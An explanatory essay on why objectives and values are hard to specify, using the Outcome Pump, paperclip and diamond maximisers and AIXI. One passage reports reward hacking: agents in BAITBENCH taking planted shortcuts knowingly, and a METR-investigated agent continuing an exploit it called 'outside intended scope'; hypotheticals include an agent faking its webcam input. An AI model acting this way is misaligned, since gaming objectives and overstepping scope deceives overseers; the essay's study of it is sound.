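# Why Objectives and Values Are Hard to Specify Precisely

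## What does it mean to specify an objective completely?

An objective is the result that someone wants a system to bring about, expressed as a ranking or scoring of outcomes. A specification is the text, formula or program that someone writes to define that objective. People knew long before computers that good specifications are hard to write. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food did too. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the modern form of this warning in 1960, when he wrote that we should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ..." (quoted in Großmann, 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*).

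Even an objective that can be described fairly precisely may leave some cases unclear. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the online puzzle in which people pick the tiles of a picture that contain a traffic light. A designer can describe that target fairly precisely, whereas for many other tasks mathematical language does not capture the nuances of what the designer intends. But it may still be unclear whether the pole counts, or a traffic light on a poster. People mostly settle such cases by guessing what the puzzle's author would accept, using knowledge that appears nowhere in the instructions.

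### Objectives, utility functions and optimisers

Suppose someone prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and vanilla to none. That ranking is an objective. A utility function represents it by giving each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, gives no ice cream a 0, vanilla a 5 and chocolate an 8. The sizes of the numbers matter only when chance is involved. An even chance of chocolate or nothing is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is less than the 5 for a certain vanilla, while a 70% chance of chocolate is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which is more.

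The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes how to derive the 5 from the person's preferences, using a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The method is to find the gamble between the best and worst options that the person likes exactly as much as the middle one. For this ice-cream eater, it is a 5-in-8 chance of chocolate, since 5/8 × 8 = 5. Only the relative gaps between the numbers matter, so doubling them all or adding 5 to each changes no choice.

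An optimiser is a system that searches for the outcome that scores highest on its objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, emphasise the search. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. The optimiser was the person who searched possible designs for one that would hold water. Given the ice-cream numbers and the gambles above, an optimiser would compute 4, 5 and 5.6 and choose the gamble that scores 5.6. It would also choose the highest-scoring gamble under any other numbers, including ones someone had typed in by mistake.

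### What the text leaves out

A cake recipe is a specification too, and the cook is its interpreter, meaning the person, machine or program that turns a specification into verdicts on particular cases. The cook also brings background knowledge, which is what an interpreter must already know, or share with the author, to apply the text as the author meant it. *value is complex and fragile*, an online introduction to the subject, lists a few instructions that recipes omit: don't use squid, don't use gamma radiation, don't use Toyotas. Human cooks don't need this list, which could be extended forever.

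Not all background knowledge is common sense of this kind. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt to an AI agent as a "lossy projection" of what the user has in mind. The lost information includes requirements the user never stated and constraints the user took for granted. It also includes alternatives the user considered and rejected without leaving a record, and even a sensible stranger could not guess those.

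An objective written in formal notation still depends on information outside it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, calls for a specification of which effects are acceptable, a separate world model that describes how the system affects the outside world, and a verifier that checks the system and supplies a proof. The specification alone can't determine whether an action is acceptable, because it doesn't describe what the action does.

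### Two tests

A specification is complete if it assigns an evaluation to every outcome the system could bring about. It is self-contained if an interpreter can apply it without knowledge or judgement from outside the text. A specification can have either property without the other.

*Artificial Addition*, a 2007 parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, is set in a world where nobody knows how addition works. Engineers there make calculators by typing in sums one at a time, for numbers from zero to one hundred. A user who enters twenty-one plus sixteen gets thirty-seven, but entering two hundred plus two hundred produces an error message. The table is practically self-contained, since using it only requires matching a question to an entry, but it is far from complete because it leaves out every sum involving a number above one hundred.

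*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discusses the wish "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". This wish covers every outcome about which there is something the speaker should wish, but its wording specifies almost nothing about what that is. An interpreter who did not already know what the speaker should wish for would learn nothing from the words.

A specification can pass both tests, being complete and self-contained, and still state the wrong objective. For example, a rule that ranks desserts by weight covers every dessert and needs only a pair of scales to apply, but it doesn't help someone who wants chocolate.

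A person's preferences may also have gaps. A utility function can represent a person's ranking of finitely many options only if the person can compare any two of them, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may not always be able to. For example, someone may be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill such gaps without contradiction, which leaves open how to fill them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that exhaustive specification is infeasible because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases implicit. Anyone who writes a complete specification will therefore have to decide some cases for the first time.

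### The Outcome Pump

In Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, a person in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is trapped inside. The person owns an Outcome Pump, a fictional device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the device is connected to a coin and the chosen outcome is heads, the coin comes up heads when flipped. The device has no mind and takes no instructions in English.

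The pump's user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset, through a setting that Yudkowsky calls the future function. If the chance of a reset is 99% on heads and 1% on tails, a fair coin lands tails 99 times in 100. In general, a future's final probability is proportional to its ordinary probability times the chance that the pump doesn't reset it. The future function therefore acts as a utility function, and the pump behaves as an optimiser.

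The user shows the pump's scanners a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, and defines the rest of her body as whatever is connected to the match. The user then sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building, and presses Enter. The gas main explodes, blowing the building apart and hurling her body away from the centre at great speed.

This was a decent specification by the two tests. It scored nearly every future, though how it would score a body in several pieces is less clear, and applying it required only a scanner and a measurement of distance. But the user wanted the mother to go on living and had specified only distance.

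The pump has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function gives a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses it, so the pump should avoid outcomes that would upset the user that much. But as the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them. The function penalised only pressing the button, so it applied no penalty to a future in which the user died before they could press it.

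Suppose the user could try again and ruled out explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. This time the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck, so the wish needs more conditions. Yudkowsky drafts a longer one in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, which tries to write wishes without loopholes. His version defines the mother as the woman who gave birth to the speaker and shares half the speaker's genes. It forbids exploding the building, crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has an outside, and waiting until the fire is over for a rescue worker to carry out the corpse.

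The wish keeps needing patches because each one records a single result of a person's judgement and leaves out the process that produced it. A person rejects the plan to blow up the burning building by looking ahead and seeing that the mother would die, not by consulting a stored rule against it. Yudkowsky writes that with enough patches, the wish turns into "a giant lookup table" that records the user's judgement of every possible path through time. The table is like the calculator from *Artificial Addition*, but with rescues in place of sums. A finished table would be complete and self-contained, and it would state the right objective. But there are too many possible futures to finish it, just as there are too many chess positions to program a chess machine by entering a move for each.

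The user cares about more than the mother's survival. They would rather she escaped unburned than burned, and would rather a firefighter led her out than a monster seized her, though the monster is better than the fire. The user would accept the family dog's death to save her, but must also decide whether to accept a convicted murderer's death or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether the answer changes if she has eighteen months to live anyway. Yudkowsky grants that a finite program could reproduce all these judgements, but denies that even the shortest such program would be small. The essay concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

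People miss the gaps in their own wishes because they never consider the plans they would hate. In a real example Yudkowsky gives, some early biologists expected that selection for small populations would make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of young females. In hindsight, it is obvious that cannibals leave more offspring than animals that hold back, but the biologists had thought only of the solution they would have chosen.

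The disaster depends on how hard the pump optimises as well as on how the wish is worded. Suppose, to invent some figures, that firefighters get the mother out in one future in a hundred and an explosion throws her clear in one in a million. If the pump simply resets every future in which she is still inside after twenty minutes, a rescue remains ten thousand times as likely as the explosion, and the clumsy wish will very probably be good enough. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the future function favours it by a factor of more than ten thousand. Yudkowsky's function can do that because it keeps rewarding extra distance, and elsewhere in the essay he sets reset probabilities as high as 99.999999%. So a gap in a specification matters more the harder the optimiser pushes towards extreme scores. With a gentler push, the result is more likely to be an ordinary event, which will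 already meet many of the requirements the author forgot to write.

A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay raises another objection to the conclusion. A genie choosing between 200 years of life with a 20% risk of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% risk may well choose wrongly, but the wisher will hardly mind. A genie that grants long life by turning the wisher into a fungal colony has made a terrible mistake, but one that is easy to foresee. If mistakes generally matter little in the hard cases, a tolerable wish needs much less than the full table. This seems right, and "an entire human morality" is probably too strong. But it helps only if the interpreter can tell which cases are easy, and the pump has no information about whether people object to becoming fungus.

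Milder versions of the story occur in machine learning. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that such an agent is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers specified it. In some cases the score itself is at fault, as the distance measure was. In others the score is reasonable, but the designers left a constraint on the environment implicit and the agent exploited that omission to avoid the intended task.

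### Stating, understanding and pursuing

The pump understands nothing, so the outcome depends entirely on what the user manages to state. With other systems, even a good statement can fail, because the machine may misunderstand what the user meant, or understand it and do something else. Discussions of AI often don't distinguish between these failures. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay insisting that it concerns the complexity of human values and was never a claim that a superintelligence could not understand them. There has since been some dispute over this point.

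Hubinger and colleagues use the terms outer and inner alignment to separate stating an objective from pursuing it. Outer alignment means that the objective programmers specify for training matches the goal they have in mind. Inner alignment means that the trained system's own objective, if it is an optimiser, matches the specified one. They imagine an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may reliably head for the red objects. The programmers stated the objective correctly, so rewording it would not have helped.

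A machine can also understand an objective and not pursue it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and recorded whether AI agents took them. In 42.9% of runs they did not. For six of the seven agents, a language model acting as judge found signs in the large majority of the remaining runs that the agent knew what it was doing. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed awareness in 88.4% of the runs where it took a shortcut, but explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in only 1.1%. It mostly presented the shortcut as a successful strategy, so its awareness is weak evidence that it had grasped what the designers wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the validity in 34.7% and submitted the result anyway. Großmann cites a clearer case from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One agent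 noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same, and concluded that they should continue.

The rest of this discussion is about the difficulty of specifying objectives in the strict sense, which means stating them. Understanding and pursuing an objective are relevant when they change what the statement has to contain. An interpreter that already knows a great deal about people can work from a much shorter statement than the Outcome Pump could, if it also acts on what it knows.

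## Why is "maximise paperclips" so hard to write down?

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only objective is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. This objective looks much easier to state than the wish to rescue someone's mother, because paperclips raise no moral questions and people rarely disagree about what one is.

### Where the example comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the paperclip example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first used it to argue that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be something completely arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later used it to describe an accident in which a well-meaning team of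 programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Yudkowsky mentioned a mind devoted to making paperclips on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, about five months before Bostrom's paper went online. This doesn't show who thought of the idea first, since Bostrom probably wrote the paper some months before presenting it that summer. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message he remembered writing.

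The two men also drew different lessons from the story. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an online wiki entry by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, reports that many readers took it to be about an AI told to manufacture paperclips by its makers. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a failure of inner alignment. In his version, the makers ask for something else, but the AI's internal processes converge on a goal that looks arbitrary to people, such as filling the universe with molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips.

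In the squiggle version, the machine's objective is whatever shape it ended up with, so nobody has to define a paperclip. The machine is just as dangerous if no English word fits that shape. Only someone who wants actual paperclips, and has to write that down, faces the problem of defining one.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi or maximising paperclips, than one with human-like values. That is probably right, but maximising paperclips is a less well-defined goal than calculating pi, because nothing settles what counts as a paperclip in the way that arithmetic settles every decimal of pi.

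### A first formula

Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the agent a utility function equal to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If there are N clips and they last t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N seconds, then

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N.

Two clips that last ten seconds each and one that lasts five score a total of 25. A single clip that lasts a year scores about as much as 31.5 million clips that last one second each.

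This formula includes a decision that "maximise paperclips" leaves open. The goal of Bostrom's machine was to manufacture clips. An agent that scores points for manufacture could bend a wire into a clip, straighten it, bend it again and count two, although there was never more than one. If the agent instead scores points for the clips that exist at some moment, someone has to choose the moment. Counting clip-seconds avoids both problems, but it gives one clip kept for ten years the same score as ten clips thrown away after one year, and few people who ask for paperclips believe those are worth the same.

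### Defining a clip by its shape

To compute N, the agent needs a rule for deciding which objects are paperclips. A commenter in an online discussion described how to make a paperclip from a wire 10 cm long and 1 mm in diameter, made of 99.8% iron and 0.2% carbon. The stretches from 2 to 2.5 cm, from 2.75 to 3.25 cm and from 5.25 to 5.75 cm are bent into half-circles, all turning the same way, so that the wire spirals inward.

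No wire can satisfy this recipe, though it looks exact. Each bend uses 0.5 cm of wire, and a half-circle of that length is 2 × 0.5/π ≈ 0.32 cm across, so all three bends have the same width. In an inward spiral, each bend has to be narrower than the one before. With equal bends, the second would run the wire into its own first leg. Under a literal reading, N is therefore zero in every possible future, and an optimiser has no basis for choosing between them. A person with pliers would make the later bends tighter, perhaps without noticing the mistake, because they know what a paperclip looks like.

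Suppose someone corrects the widths and adds tolerances, since no real wire is exactly 10 cm long. The recipe still wrongly excludes brass clips, plastic-coated clips, triangular clips and any clip that a thick document has bent a little too far. It also wrongly accepts some useless objects. A clip grips because its wire twists slightly and springs back, but the recipe specifies only the alloy, not how springy the wire is. A wire that is too soft, or ten thousand correctly bent wires welded into a lump, can therefore fit the recipe and hold nothing.

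An obvious fix is to drop the dimensions and keep the shape, so that clips of any size count, but this rewards the agent for making tiny ones. The recipe's clip contains about 0.6 g of steel, enough for a billion copies a thousand times smaller in every direction. The agent gains by shrinking the clips further until they become too fragile to last. A wire one atom wide stops being a clip when a single atom moves, so the best size is probably somewhat larger, but still far too small for anyone to pick up.

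The shape-only rule also counts a planet-sized clip as a paperclip. This mistake does little harm if the score is the number of clips, because the agent would use a planet's worth of steel to make just one. But if the designer responded to the microscopic clips by scoring total weight instead, the agent might make giant ones. It's hard to tell which errors in a definition matter without knowing which ones the agent can easily exploit to raise its score.

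Another suggestion from the same discussion is to collect a million clips from different manufacturers, keep the 10,000 that are most alike, and accept any object that falls within their range of variation on every dimension. This avoids having to describe the shape. The person who suggested it said it only had to pick out some things that everyone would call paperclips, even if it missed others. That is good enough for a person placing an order, but it works less well for a maximiser, which would treat everything outside the definition as raw material and melt down the world's triangular steel clips to make approved ones.

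The agent also needs a list of dimensions on which to compare objects with the sample. Every clip in the sample was made on Earth in the last century or two, so if the list includes place and date, a clip made on Mars or in the year 2500 fails. A list of only size and shape would again let through the wire that is too soft to grip.

### Defining a clip by its use

In most of these failures, the object can't do a paperclip's job, so the definition might be "a thing that holds sheets of paper together". This would wrongly include staples, glue and a heavy ornament used as a paperweight, and exclude every clip still in its box.

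Changing "holds" to "could hold" means the clips in the box count again, but the definition must now specify how many sheets a clip must hold, who puts it on and how roughly people handle the bundle. It must also define paper, because a microscopic clip could hold two microscopic flakes of it. If the maximiser succeeds, it may use up all the paper and all the people who might have used the clips. N would then fall to zero under "holds", while "could hold" would still count a universe full of working paperclips that nobody will ever use.

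Government buyers have long worked on this problem, and they define paperclips by both shape and use. The Federal Supply Service's *Clips, paper* (1952), an American federal specification, was six pages long and replaced one from 1935. A later revision, *Clip, Paper, Wire* (1988), was eleven pages long and included a section on other applicable specifications.

*Clip, Paper* (A-A-2792A, 1994), a US government purchase description, takes seven pages to describe clam-type clips, which come out of a dispenser. It gives dimensions for three sizes, with tolerances of ±1 mm or ±0.5 mm. The clips must pass through the dispenser without jamming, hold paper without letting it slip out, and have no defects that could endanger the user or affect how they work. The inspection rules call for random samples, with acceptable defect levels of 4% for construction and workmanship and 2.5% for physical characteristics.

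A description like this deals with most of the bad cases. The dimensions exclude microscopic clips, fused clips would jam the dispenser, and clips made from wire that was too soft would fail the holding test. But the description isn't self-contained, because an inspector has to judge what counts as a hazard, and the government reserves the right to carry out inspections itself. Writing it is also much easier than specifying the maximiser's objective, since it only has to help a buyer reject bad clips from suppliers who make clips for a living. It doesn't have to rule out harmful ways of getting materials, such as taking iron from the buyer's office.

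### Counting the clips

Even if people agreed on whether each object was a paperclip, the agent would still need a rule for adding up the paperclips.

A solid block of steel contains a region with exactly the shape of a paperclip, and shifting that region by a thousandth of a millimetre gives another. If such regions count as paperclips, the block contains infinitely many overlapping clips and the agent can stop work. So the rule has to require separate objects, and it must also specify how to count two clips that touch, are welded together at one point, or share a length of wire.

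Changing the time horizon can reverse the agent's choice of plan. A machine might be able to make 1,000 clips a day, or to spend five days building a better machine that makes 5,000 a day. After six days the first plan has produced 6,000 clips and the second 5,000. After ten days the totals are 10,000 and 25,000. An agent with a very long horizon may spend a very long time making things other than paperclips.

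A designer might hope to limit this by discounting, which gives later clips less weight. Bostrom explains that ordinary exponential discounting may not help, because it shrinks both the resources a space probe will gather in 100 million years and the resources used to launch it at that date to almost nothing in today's terms, by the same factor. Expansion that would be worthwhile now therefore remains worthwhile later.

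"Maximise paperclips" also doesn't specify how the agent should treat risk. Suppose it can have 100 clips for certain, or take an even chance of 201 clips or none, with every clip lasting equally long. The gamble scores higher under Yudkowsky's formula, since 0.5 × 201 = 100.5. An agent that maximises the expected square root of the number of clips would choose the certain option, which scores 10 against about 7.1 for the gamble. Both agents always prefer more paperclips to fewer, so either could fairly be called a paperclip maximiser.

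The sum may also fail to rank plans. If the universe lasts forever, a plan that makes one lasting clip a day and a plan that makes a million a day both have an infinite total. Comparing the running totals day by day favours the second plan, but that is an extra rule, and it can't rank two plans whose totals keep overtaking each other. Any plan with even a one-in-a-billion chance of endless production also has an infinite expected total, so expected totals can't rank such plans either.

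Some of these choices follow from what the word "paperclip" means, and others from what people use paperclips for. The table is based on how an ordinary office uses them.

| Choice | Settled by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-shaped regions inside a steel block | The word | Nobody calls a block of steel a heap of paperclips |
| Unused clips in a box | The word | They are paperclips before anyone uses them |
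| Microscopic or planet-sized clips | Its purpose | Neither can hold office paper |
| Two clips welded together | Its purpose | It depends on whether each still grips |
| Clips where no paper exists | Its purpose | The word still fits, but the clips have no use |
| Clips made, clips existing or clip-seconds | Its purpose | An office wants clips to be there when it needs them |
| The exact point at which unbending ruins a clip | Nothing | The grip weakens gradually, and no one needs a sharp line |
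| Gambles over a month's supply | Its purpose | Running out is worse than having twice as many |
| Gambles over astronomical numbers | Nothing | No use of paperclips bears on them |
| A horizon of a billion years | Nothing | No office plans that far ahead |
| Comparing infinite totals | Nothing | Ordinary uses involve finite numbers |

The entries under "its purpose" raise a problem. An office that uses a few thousand clips a year doesn't want the number maximised, so anyone who consulted its purpose consistently would start by crossing out "maximise". A designer who keeps the word has to make up the remaining answers.

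### Asking for only 32

Bostrom argues that an agent could acquire resources without limit even if its goal specified a fixed number, such as "to make 32 paperclips". After making the clips, the agent could use some extra resources to check that there really were 32 and that they met the specification, and then check again.

Suppose the agent scores 1 if there are 32 clips and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is the probability it assigns to having succeeded. If it is 99.99% sure after the first count and a second count would make it 99.9999% sure, counting again raises its expected score by only 0.000099. Stopping would gain nothing, so the agent counts again. Each further test brings a smaller gain, but the agent will keep testing as long as there is some gain and testing carries no penalty.

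A person who had to make 32 paperclips would count them once or twice and then stop, because they have other things to do. A designer can imitate this by subtracting a small penalty from the agent's score for each count. A penalty of 0.0001 is enough to make the second count not worthwhile. But the designer then has to set a penalty for everything the agent might use up, including electricity, land and other people's time, and the goal of making paperclips doesn't determine how large those penalties should be.

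A deadline also helps. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that a short time horizon makes long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. If the score depends only on whether 32 clips exist at noon, nothing the agent does after noon can improve it, although the agent may still seize whatever is useful before then. A reader of the notes proposed letting the agent accept about 95% certainty of success. That removes the reason to keep counting, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer a plan that uses one workshop over one that uses a continent, if both reach the threshold.

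Another reader proposed asking for ten paperclips and then nothing, without killing people, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. The reader argued that if a machine can't understand that condition, there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips" either. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats only the condition as vague, since both parts of the request depend on knowledge from outside the text. But the condition depends on more of it. Someone can check for ten paperclips by looking at a desk. To check that the world is going on as usual, they have to decide which changes matter, because making even ten clips uses some steel and electricity.

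### Winning at Go

The board game Go has an objective without these gaps. Two players place black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a grid. Under one common way of scoring, each player gets a point for every stone they have on the board and every empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also gets a fixed bonus, which usually includes half a point to prevent draws. A few lines of code can apply this rule to any of the more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions.

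The questions that arose for the paperclip agent have answers in Go. A point is black, white or empty, so there are no partial stones. The game ends when both players pass, and a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from going on forever. Winning by half a point is as good as winning by fifty, so only the probability of winning matters when a player takes a risk. The score depends on the colour at each point, not on the size of the stones, so a player gains nothing by using microscopic ones.

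The rules achieve this by leaving out nearly everything in the room. They don't cover an opponent who faints or a cat that walks across the board, so a robot playing a person in a hall would need further instructions about both. Paperclips exist only in the world outside the game, so their definition can't leave that world out. A diamond may seem easier to define, since we can describe its carbon atoms and the bonds between them without mentioning what anyone uses it for.

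## Why does a definition in physical terms not settle the matter?

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* gives an imaginary machine the objective of maximizing the amount of diamond, defined in physical terms. This amount is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent (electron-sharing) bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms, as they do in a real diamond. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the time each carbon atom spends bonded in this way, added up over all carbon atoms.

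This definition has the same form as the paperclip formula, but it counts atoms instead of clips and leaves far fewer questions open. The machine has no reason to make its diamonds tiny, because atoms at a surface lack a fourth carbon neighbour, so dust scores worse than one large crystal. The definition also counts some atoms that aren't in diamond, such as the central carbon atom in each molecule of neopentane, a flammable gas, which is bonded to four other carbon atoms. But a maximiser wouldn't exploit this, since only one carbon atom in five counts in neopentane, while nearly every atom counts in a large diamond.

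Arbital uses the goal of making diamonds because it contains none of the complexity of human values. If it is still hard to write a program that pursues this goal, even with unlimited computing power, then complex values can't be the whole explanation for the difficulty. Arbital also simplifies the machine's situation. In the easiest version of the problem, the machine runs on a computer outside the physics it acts on and never meets another agent like itself.

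A physical definition still has to be connected to the machine's model of the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles to this. An ontology is the set of kinds of things a model treats as existing. The first obstacle is an unknown substrate, where the programmers don't know what diamonds are ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but there may be something beneath quarks. The second is an unknown representation, where the programmers know exactly what diamonds are but can't identify them in the machine's model.

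### AIXI has nowhere to count diamonds

AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives an input, part of which is a numerical reward. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, and gives exponentially more weight to simpler ones. In one common version, each hypothesis is a program q that predicts the agent's inputs from its actions, and a program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^−ℓ(q). AIXI drops every program whose predictions have failed, and then takes the action a with the highest value of

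Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × R(q, a),

where the sum runs over the surviving programs and R(q, a) is the total reward that q predicts if the agent takes action a and then follows its best plan.

Suppose only two programs survive, one of 10 bits and one of 13 (unrealistically short, to keep the numbers simple). The shorter has eight times the weight, so it gets a probability of 8/9 and the longer gets 1/9. For some risky action, the shorter program predicts a total reward of 1 and the longer predicts 20, so the expected reward is (8 × 1 + 20)/9, or about 3.1. If both programs predict 2 for a safe action, AIXI takes the risky one.

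This calculation uses only the rewards that the programs predict, and AIXI treats everything else inside them as a black box. One program might predict the picture from AIXI's webcam by simulating atoms, and another by simulating quantum fields. Arbital gives the example of a program that simulates a large universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation in it, and motivates that civilisation to predict the webcam's output. To count diamonds in this program, someone would have to decode the civilisation's thoughts and hope that it had already worked out how much diamond surrounds AIXI. There is no general rule for getting a diamond count from a program that predicts well.

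The programmers do know what the inputs mean, so they might reward AIXI for pictures of diamonds. AIXI could then earn the reward by building a device that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

### Scoring histories and programs

A more promising idea is to replace the reward with a utility function. In *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility*, an online essay, this function scores the agent's whole history of actions and inputs. Designers can still get the scoring wrong. In the essay's hypothetical example, they give high scores to histories in which the agent seems to save a damsel in distress, and the resulting agent saves a princess by playing Super Mario.

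In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen (2012) proposes scoring the program itself. If the world runs on program q, then q and the agent's actions determine everything that happens, including events the agent can't see. Mennen therefore replaces R(q, a) in the formula with U(q, y), where y is the agent's sequence of actions. Faking the webcam picture no longer helps, because U depends on what happens behind the camera. But someone still has to write a U that can recognise diamond in any program, which is the unknown-representation gap again.

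The two proposals are equally expressive. Suppose someone could look inside the 10-bit and 13-bit programs and found 90 diamonds in the shorter one's world and none in the longer one's. A function of histories could then score the present history at 8/9 × 90 = 80, the expected number of diamonds given everything the agent has seen. So a function of AIXI's inputs and actions can, in principle, track diamonds. Arbital correctly states that AIXI can maximise only direct functions of its sensory input, but the obstacle is that nobody knows how to write the right function.

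Mennen's method works if one of the agent's programs simulates the world exactly. As a commenter on the princess essay points out, none of them does if the world is at least as computationally complex as the agent. The utility function then scores approximations, which the agent kept because they predict its inputs well, and a program can do that without getting the number of diamonds right.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, developed a general theory of AIXI with utility functions other than reward. They still define utility on histories of actions and inputs, and they require it to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to it. Without this condition there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once and receives 1 − 1/t if it presses at step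 t. Pressing at step 100 gives 0.99 and pressing at step 1,000 gives 0.999, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that never presses gets nothing. A plain total of diamond-time would probably fail the continuity condition in a universe that never ends, because most of the total is always still to come.

Wyeth and Hutter's theory also has to deal with programs that stop making predictions partway through, which many researchers read as a chance that the agent dies. In another of their examples, one action gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 2 but carries a 50% risk of ending the interaction, and each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3, because the agent collects nothing after it dies. Counting nothing after death makes sense for reward but not for diamonds,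 which go on existing after the agent that made them is gone. A diamond maximiser's utility function would need to score what happens after the agent's last input.

In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth doubts that a safe and useful utility function is easy to write down, and says the paper doesn't tackle that problem directly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) moves further from the problem. It describes an agent that predicts its future rewards from its history without modelling the environment, so it has no model in which anyone could look for diamonds.

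### An agent that believes only in atoms

Programmers could try to close the representation gap by choosing the representation themselves. Arbital describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei and build an agent called AIXI-atomic. Its only hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms. In each simulation, a carbon atom is a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To measure the diamond in any future it considers, the agent counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

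Arbital makes the rest of the problem as easy as possible. It assumes that the programmers have patched the rules of classical physics to fit everything they have observed, since the original rules fail even for some everyday phenomena, such as the light from hot objects. It also assumes that the agent runs on a single impermeable computer and knows how to convert simulated light falling on its webcam into the data it expects to receive. This setup suits AIXI's design because AIXI already treats itself as acting on its environment from outside, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains.

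If the agent runs in the real universe, it will eventually see the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that atoms have nuclei, because none of its hypotheses include nuclei. It has to find the simplest universe of classical atoms that would produce the same data. According to Arbital, that universe contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

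The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the outer universe, where it believes the giant computer stands. It would treat a diamond in our universe as only a pattern in that computer's memory and would not count it. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do. The agent would have no reason to fill our universe with diamonds, even though its rule for counting diamonds was exactly what the programmers intended.

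Arbital describes this agent as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. The description is a metaphor, but the mathematics supports it. An agent compares actions by their expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(w, a),

where P(w) is the probability of world w. If quantum worlds have probability zero, they add nothing to the sum. If they have positive probability but the same utility whatever the agent does, they add the same amount for every action. In both cases they have no effect on which action comes out best. An agent that can't believe in quantum worlds therefore behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to everything in them.

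Today's programmers know about quantum fields and wouldn't make this particular mistake, but Arbital points out that people have known about them for less than a century and may yet discover something beneath them. That worry is reasonable, but Arbital gives a better one that doesn't depend on new physics. A practical agent would use a model with several levels, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would probably find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before it revised its physics. For example, a one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, and an agent could save a lot of memory by storing it as a shape, a repeating lattice and a list of defects. A rule that counts type-6 objects would then return zero, even though the agent's beliefs about diamonds hadn't changed.

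### When a category comes apart

People usually cope with such discoveries easily. A jeweller who learns that carbon atoms have nuclei still wants diamonds, and takes "carbon atom" to mean a nucleus with six protons and its electrons. Arbital uses the term "utility rebinding" for this step, in which an agent attaches an old utility function to a new model of the world. Arbital reported no known candidate formula for doing this.

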